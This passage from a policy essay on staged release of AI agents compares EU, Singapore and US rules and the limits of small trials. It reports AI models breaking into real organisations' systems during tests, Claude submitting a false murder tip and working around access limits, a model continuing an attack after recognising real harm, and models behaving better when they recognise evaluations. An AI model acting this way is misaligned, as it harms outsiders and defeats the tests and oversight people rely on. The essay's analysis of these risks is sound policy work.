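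Article 72 requires the supplier to monitor the system for as long as it is in use. The supplier must collect and analyse data on its performance, check that it still meets the requirements and, where relevant, examine how it interacts with other AI systems. This last duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring interaction tests. Much of the evidence will be in the benefits office's files, so the office's contract with the supplier should specify what the office must share, such as the number of decisions overturned on appeal.

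If a system breaks the rules, authorities can order the supplier to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They can also require changes to a system that follows the rules but is dangerous. People can complain to the authorities, and a claimant seriously harmed by a decision can ask the office to explain the agent's role in it.

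The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These are the dates now in force:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have a sandbox running, alone or with others |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for the listed uses, such as benefits and hiring |
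| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply |

Until December 2027, it is harder for a company to test a benefits agent under *Article 60* than to sell it without that testing. The test requires an approved plan and the claimants' consent, whereas the company can sell the agent without yet meeting the high-risk requirements, although data protection law still applies.

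The treatment of older systems also works against staged release. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and later copies of the same design share the exemption. A supplier that sells its agent to one town in November 2027 could sell the unchanged agent to a hundred more in 2028. Because of the first sale, the supplier would not have to provide any evidence until 2030, whereas a staged release would use that sale to gather evidence for the others. Offices would also have a reason to keep an outdated model, since replacing it might end the exemption.

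### Singapore's guidance

Singapore launched IMDA's framework for agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses on deploying agents. IMDA published an updated version on 20 May, according to Rahmat Lim's *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

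Singapore's framework for agentic AI covers four areas: limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, adding technical controls and helping users act responsibly. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, it advises organisations to test an agent's entire workflow before deployment and, if several agents work together, to test the whole group. They should then release agents gradually, at first limiting who can use them or which features they have. GovTech limited both users and features when it introduced its coding assistants.

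A benefits office following this advice might start with five experienced clerks and the simplest claims. It would test the whole process, from application to payment, because an agent that reads forms perfectly may still send money to an old bank account. The advice gives more practical help with staging than the EU's Act does, and it applies to organisations that use agents as well as to developers.

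But nobody outside the office would approve its plan or check its results. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that following the framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. An office could therefore skip every stage without violating the framework, and a family the agent wrongly refused would have to rely on other law. However, IMDA could revise its advice four months after launch, which would be very hard with a statute.

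### What researchers recommend

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the second *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in July, after a meeting that Singapore organised in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from AI companies, government safety institutes and universities. IMDA employees helped coordinate the writing, but the text describes a scientific consensus, "not a policy document".

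A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under one of them, *validated deployment*, an organisation would need evidence and a person with the authority to decide whenever it releases, updates or withdraws an agent.

This would probably make the most difference to updates. If a supplier replaced the model behind the benefits agent, the office would keep using the old one until it had rerun its tests, much as ESMA expects trading firms to retest after a material change. Without such a rule, the office might learn of the change only from the release notes.

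Withdrawing an agent needs similar care. Knight Capital made its losses worse by removing new code. If the benefits office switches off its agent with 300 claims half finished, somebody has to decide who will complete them and whether to recheck the agent's recent decisions. If the withdrawal plan doesn't cover these questions, whoever is on duty will have to answer them.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their ten principles varies, and that methods for groups of agents and their supply chains are still being researched. They recommend "cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials" for studies of how AI affects mental health, not for agents in general. In their view, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and developers need stronger incentives to use them. Governments, unlike a research agenda, can provide those incentives.

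### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is his preferred name for AI in general. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

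On 3 December the leaders of the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the goals. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a news report that calls the accord "nonbinding". According to Reuters, the companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

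None of the reported commitments requires staged release. Like the British regulators' letter on personal agents, the accord leaves the size of the first release to the company. A developer could apparently give a new agent to 100 million people on its first day and still meet all four deadlines. The accord also does not cover how a hospital or a benefits office should introduce an agent it has bought.

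Outside auditors could still strengthen the gates that companies set for themselves, such as the one that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. An auditor with access to the test results could check whether the company applied its standard consistently and whether it changed that standard after seeing a score. The audit would have to cover release decisions, and the public would benefit more if the auditor published its findings. Companies choose and pay their auditors, so the Stanford report's concern about auditors who depend on developers for access applies here too.

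Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. Under a separate voluntary framework, based on an executive order of 2 June, the government reviews the most advanced models. This framework could be closer to a real gate if a bad review can delay a release. But in September, advocacy groups complained in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government had not made the framework public.

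### Who can stop a release?

The EU's approach needs two columns because its rules for a trial differ so much from its rules for a sale.

| | EU: trial outside a sandbox | EU: sale of a benefits agent | Singapore's framework | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the gate | A national authority, though its silence can count as approval | The supplier | The organisation using the agent | The AI company |
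| Evidence needed | A plan that meets the conditions | The supplier's own assessment against the Act | Tests of the whole workflow, with results the organisation judges | Internal controls, with outside audits |
| After a failure | The company reports it, then fixes, suspends or ends the test | Authorities can order changes, withdrawal or recall, and impose fines | The organisation answers for it under existing law | No reported penalty |

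Suppose the benefits agent wrongly refuses 40 families in one month. In an EU trial, this could be a serious incident if the refusals broke laws that protect fundamental rights. The supplier would then have to report it, and the agent could not continue unless the supplier reduced the danger. In Singapore, the office would decide whether to stop using the agent. In the US, the accord would not help the families. Any rule that did would probably come from a state, a court or the office's contract with its supplier.

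The EU's trial rules therefore protect people best, but they apply to a small part of an agent's lifecycle. Singapore's advice covers more of the rollout but has much less force. The EU's trial rules also concern tests on real people. The Commission's inquiry into agents that left developers' test environments (see "What a small trial cannot show") raises the question of how far the Act applies to internal tests.

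None of the three sets a threshold that an agent must meet before moving from a small release to a large one. A single threshold could not suit both a benefits agent and a coding assistant, but the rules could require each organisation to set its own before it starts. The EU could do this without amending the AI Act again, because *Article 60* already tasks the Commission with specifying what a testing plan must contain. For the benefits office, the plan could state the highest acceptable rate of wrong decisions on complicated claims, the number of such claims the trial must include, and who will stop the agent if it exceeds that rate.

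## What a small trial cannot show

A benefits office could name that rate in advance, test enough complicated claims, pass, and still run into unexpected failures a year later. Staging depends on the assumptions that early failures resemble later ones, somebody notices failures in time, and people can undo the damage. These assumptions can fail in at least five ways, even in a carefully run trial.

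### Harm that appears only at scale

Suppose 1,000 clinics each try the same phone agent for 30 days without a failure. If failures at different clinics are independent, the trial provides 30,000 clinic-days of evidence, and the 3/*n* rule excludes failure rates above about one per 10,000 clinic-days. But a faulty update could stop every agent on the same day. For common-cause failures like that, the trial provides only 30 days of evidence and excludes rates above about one every ten days. Ruling out more than one a year would take about three years, even with more clinics.

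The number of clinics does affect how bad such a failure is. If ten clinics lose their agents, they can hire temporary receptionists from a local agency. If 1,000 do, they will all need receptionists from the same agencies at once. Similarly, Waymo's cars got stuck during San Francisco's power cut because too many of them needed the same few employees at the same time.

Crowding can also make an agent look more useful than it is. Imagine that 1,000 patients want the 100 appointments that cancellations free up each week. A clinic gives 20 of these patients an agent that checks the booking page every minute, and all 20 get an appointment. The other 980 patients share the remaining 80 appointments, so their chance falls from 10 percent to about 8. The pilot looks like a success, but if all 1,000 patients had agents, each would again have a 10 percent chance, and the booking page would receive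 1,000 checks a minute.

Economists have measured this effect among job seekers. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied a programme that helped young people find work in 235 French labour markets. They randomly varied the share of job seekers offered help in each market, from none to all. People offered help were more likely to find stable jobs, but partly at the expense of job seekers who were not offered it, and the programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

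A trial of AI agents could use the same method. A developer with 50 agents to test could put them all in one small town instead of one in each of 50 towns. It would see much of the crowding of a full release while exposing no more people than the spread-out trial would. It could also switch all the agents off at once to see how the town copes. But the town could borrow staff from its neighbours, which a whole country could not do.

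The remaining protection is to grow slowly enough to notice problems that a pilot missed. A developer might limit each stage to twice as many users as the last. With monthly stages, growing from 1,000 users to about 16 million would take 14 months. Muse, by comparison, had more than 10 million users after six weeks.

### When a test reaches real people

In 2026 several developers found that their tests had reached outsiders, though developers usually count testing as the stage before anyone is exposed. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that Claude had gained access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

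In Anthropic's case, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began finding possible cases in its review. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April.

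Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic had held the records for seven months before staff came across them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

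In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a different set of problems. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access check, and got around limits on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the real-world impact minimal. It called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task.

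One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. Claude filled in the form to say it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

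Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", which seems fair. If the site had not treated the tip as spam, detectives could have followed a false lead and spoken to a grieving family long before Anthropic noticed.

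The task had sent Claude to live webpages, so Claude had not escaped from anything. The way the police site handled the tip, rather than any feature of the test, prevented the harm. The people who run such sites are in effect part of the first stage of a release, although nobody has asked them or given them a way to complain.

Developers can reply that tests exist to find such behaviour before customers do. Anthropic considers the cybersecurity incidents unlikely to recur in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out an attack. The models in the tests also ran without some safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic has since changed how it tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly accesses the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a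 person. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These are good changes, particularly the live alert, since a search months later cannot stop anything. But customers use Claude on live websites every day, so with the web cut off during tests, some faults that a live test would have revealed may now appear first in customers' accounts. Anthropic could reduce this problem by paying website owners to provide realistic copies of their sites, with forms that have no real effect. It should also have someone other than the testers confirm that an environment is closed before each test begins.

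### Does European law cover the tests?

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has asked both companies about these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the inquiry. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Office's requests to developers concern security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models can break out of the environments they run in.

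By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that it could do so in December or January. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. Rules on how the Commission evaluates models and conducts such cases have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

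The dispute is about whether the AI Act applies at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the summer's tests beyond the Commission's reach. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it publicly. This matters for OpenAI because, by its own account, a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach.

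The Act's text supports both sides. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental connection to the internet hardly fits that definition. On the other hand, developers of the most powerful models must assess risks that may come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. The people who spoke to Bloomberg similarly suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

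A laboratory that trains a hundred experimental models should not have to file documents on each, but the exemption makes much less sense for a test that breaks into somebody else's computers. The Commission could keep experiments exempt from the paperwork and still require secure test environments and prompt incident reports. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. If so, developers might be free not to report the earliest failures, which are the most important ones to learn from before later stages.

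### A model that recognises the test

In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI model may also behave better when it recognises a test, even if no engineer programmed it to. It may recognise the test because its training data includes a great deal of text about AI evaluations, and because test cases often look artificial, with invented companies and temptations that are a little too convenient.

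Recognising tests can greatly improve an agent's score. Suppose an agent misuses customer data in 4 percent of the real cases where it has the opportunity. If it recognises 75 percent of the tests and misuses no data in those, its measured rate will be 1 percent. A newer model that misuses real customers' data just as often but recognises 90 percent of the tests will have a measured rate of 0.4 percent and look much safer.

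Nolan (October 2025) reported in *'I think you're testing me'* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being evaluated. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes its safety tests, that the model showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This makes it harder to detect when a model has recognised a test, because researchers often find out by reading its reasoning.

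A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real life as a test. In the cybersecurity incidents, Claude tended to disregard evidence that it had reached the real internet. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make the situation look less like a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that real harm had become more likely but kept attacking. Developers therefore can't rely on a model to return to good behaviour once it understands that the people are real.

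A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Even if its behaviour does change, the test can still be useful, as a driving test is when the examiner's presence makes a learner more careful. Researchers can estimate the effect of recognition by comparing the model's behaviour on pairs of cases that differ only in how artificial they look. If an agent misuses data in 1 percent of the obvious tests and 3 percent of the realistic ones, researchers should plan for a rate of at least 3 percent, since the agent may have recognised some of the realistic tests too.

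A staged release is part of the remedy. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and a hospital can similarly compare an agent's error rate on real calls with its rate in tests. The comparison has to use logs and patients' records, not the agent's own account of its work. A spending limit enforced by ordinary software also helps, because it will hold whether or not the agent thinks somebody is watching.

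### An update that voids the evidence

Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. At that pace, a new model arrives about every 12 days. A clinic that reviewed 15 of its agent's decisions a day would need almost 17 days to review 250, so Google would probably have replaced the model before the clinic finished.

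Organisations don't have to adopt every new model, and most should skip some. But a supplier may change a model without asking or stop offering the old one. Keeping an old model can also be risky, because a newer one may resist prompt injection better. An office therefore needs a method of retesting agents that doesn't take months.

For decisions such as approving or refusing a claim, shadow mode lets clerks compare the old and new versions by judging only the cases where they disagree, because where they agree they are both right or both wrong. Suppose a benefits office gives both versions the same 10,000 claims, and they disagree on 150. If the old version was wrong on 60 of these and the new one on 90, the new version makes 30 more errors overall. If the old version is known to make 100 errors in 10,000 claims, the new one makes 100 − 60 + 90 = 130.

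The office should also read the 90 new errors, which affect people whose claims the old version handled correctly. If most of these people are carers or recent immigrants, the change may be unacceptable even if the total number of errors falls.

Jenkins and colleagues ask who should have the authority to suspend an agent's approval, and what evidence should be enough to restore it after the agent is updated, reconfigured or connected to new tools. A reasonable rule is to return the agent to the earliest stage whose results the change could have affected.

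| Change | Where the agent should restart |
|---|---|
| New underlying model | Shadow mode, then a small group of users, with human approval for risky actions |
| New tool or permission | The first stage, but only for actions that use it |
| New group of users or type of case | A small pilot with that group or type |
| Reworded instructions | The standard tests, then back a stage if more decisions change than a limit set in advance |
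| Urgent security fix to the surrounding software | No step back, but a quick partial rollout with automatic rollback |
| Lower spending limit or removed tool | No step back, but a check that staff can handle the extra cases |

A rule that sent every change back to the start would do harm, because staff would put up with a known error if correcting it required three weeks of supervised work. It is better to base the decision to start again on how much the agent's behaviour changes than on whether the supplier has renamed the version. One extra sentence in the instructions may change hundreds of decisions, even though a model with a new number may decide nearly every claim as before.

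Some changes are not announced. The office could run the same 200 old claims through the agent every night and have a program raise an alarm if more answers than usual differ from the previous night's. The office would then know within a day that it needed to check whether the new answers were better, which the comparison alone would not show.

### Steps that are hard to refuse

Each stage of a release can be reasonable by itself and still make the next one harder to turn down, partly because it sets a precedent. *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, an essay on an online forum, illustrates this with the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The manufacturer, Thiokol, believed the seals would hold in the worst conditions. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center believed from its own tests that the seals could survive one failure but not a series. The two agreed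 to go ahead despite this disagreement. The essay considers that decision defensible but argues that it made similar compromises more likely later. A seal failed in January 1986, destroying the shuttle Challenger and killing its crew of seven.

An organisation that releases an agent can relax its limits in the same way. If it allowed 2 percent of decisions to be wrong and the pilot shows 2.2 percent, a manager may reasonably decide that the difference is too small to matter. At the next gate, somebody will treat 2.2 percent as acceptable because it was accepted before.

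The other reason is dependence. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described what is now called *Collingridge's dilemma*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that change has become slow and expensive.

Suppose a benefits office lets its agent decide simple claims in month two and moves ten clerks to other work. In month five it lets the agent decide complicated claims too and stops training new clerks. Appeals take eight months, so the office does not learn until month 13 that the agent has been misreading the rules for parents who share custody. The office could have gone back to its clerks in an afternoon in month two, but now it would have to spend most of a year recruiting and training people while claims kept arriving.

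Staged release is partly an answer to Collingridge, since it aims to produce the knowledge while change is still easy. It succeeds only if the evidence arrives before the office comes to depend on the agent. To check this, the office can estimate at every gate how long it would take to return to the previous stage, and refuse to continue if that exceeds a limit it has set, such as four weeks. In the example, that would have meant keeping the ten clerks available until the first appeals came back.

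*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from one office to a whole society. It argues that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and pass on its ideas. If AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

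Competition pushes each institution to continue, because a company that keeps slower human staff may lose to one that replaces them. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn most of their money through AI can use that money to influence the laws on AI. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could eventually lose most of their influence over society, perhaps permanently, even if no AI system rebels or deceives anyone.

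If they are right, every gate in every release could work and the outcome could still be bad. A gate tests whether an agent handles claims well, but doesn't check how many other offices have made the same change, or whether anyone in government could still decide a claim, explain the decision to a citizen and be voted out for it.

One good objection is that people can keep power without being economically useful, as pensioners do through votes, savings and legal rights. Another is that agents could also strengthen ordinary people. A claimant with a good agent may write a better appeal than most people could afford to buy from a lawyer. A third is that the process would take years and be visible, which should give voters time to oppose it.

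The first objection is weaker than it looks, because pensioners live among workers who have a reason to protect pensions, since they expect to retire too. The second depends on who controls the agents and whether institutions still respond to appeals. The third is the strongest, but Collingridge's point applies to it, since a society may see a problem and still find it too hard to reverse. The argument remains speculative, and nobody has established how much work a society could hand over before its institutions stopped responding to people. It does more to justify a government tracking how many public decisions people still make than to justify keeping an agent off a hospital's phone line.

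One practical safeguard is to set an end date on permission to use an agent. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lasts 12 months unless the state extends it, so someone has to justify continuing. Without an end date, anyone who wants to stop using the agent has to argue for it, often against colleagues who have already reorganised their work around the agent.

### The cost of going too slowly

All these limits are reasons for caution, but waiting also harms people. If a patient runs out of blood pressure tablets because an agent is still in its pilot, no incident report will record the harm. Organisations tend to notice this kind of harm much less readily than harm an agent causes.

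We can roughly calculate when to stop testing. Suppose that releasing a prescription agent to everyone would prevent 20 serious gaps in treatment each month, but there is a 10 percent chance that the agent has a hidden fault that would harm 400 patients as badly as those gaps would before anyone found it. If the fault exists, another month of the pilot has a 60 percent chance of revealing it. The extra month would prevent an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × 400 = 24 cases of harm but allow 20 gaps in treatment, so waiting is slightly better.

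If the month passes without a problem, the chance of a hidden fault falls to 0.04/0.94, or about 4 percent. A second extra month would then prevent only about ten cases, while the delay would again cause 20, so the state should release the agent. These figures are invented, and real ones would be uncertain, but officials who made even rough estimates would have to consider both kinds of harm. The decision also depends on whether the pilot would cover new kinds of cases in the extra month, because repeating the same easy ones would reveal little.

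If one developer spends a year on its stages and a less careful competitor launches in a week, most people may end up using the competitor's agent. This is a real problem for a single company, though companies can exaggerate it, since each can cite the others as its reason to hurry. Rules that bind every developer reduce the disadvantage of being careful. Soares reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a pause so that safety research can catch up, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have backed the idea. A hospital risks much less by waiting, because few patients will change hospitals because of how it answers the phone.

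A hospital's staff may not wait for an approved agent. A nurse with 40 letters to write may paste patients' details into an agent on a personal account at home. The hospital would have no log of this, no limit on what the agent could do and no way to switch it off. A strict ban might only make the nurse more careful to hide it. The hospital could instead offer an approved agent early for a narrow task, such as drafting letters that the nurse must read before sending. It could also ask staff which other tasks they already give to their own agents.
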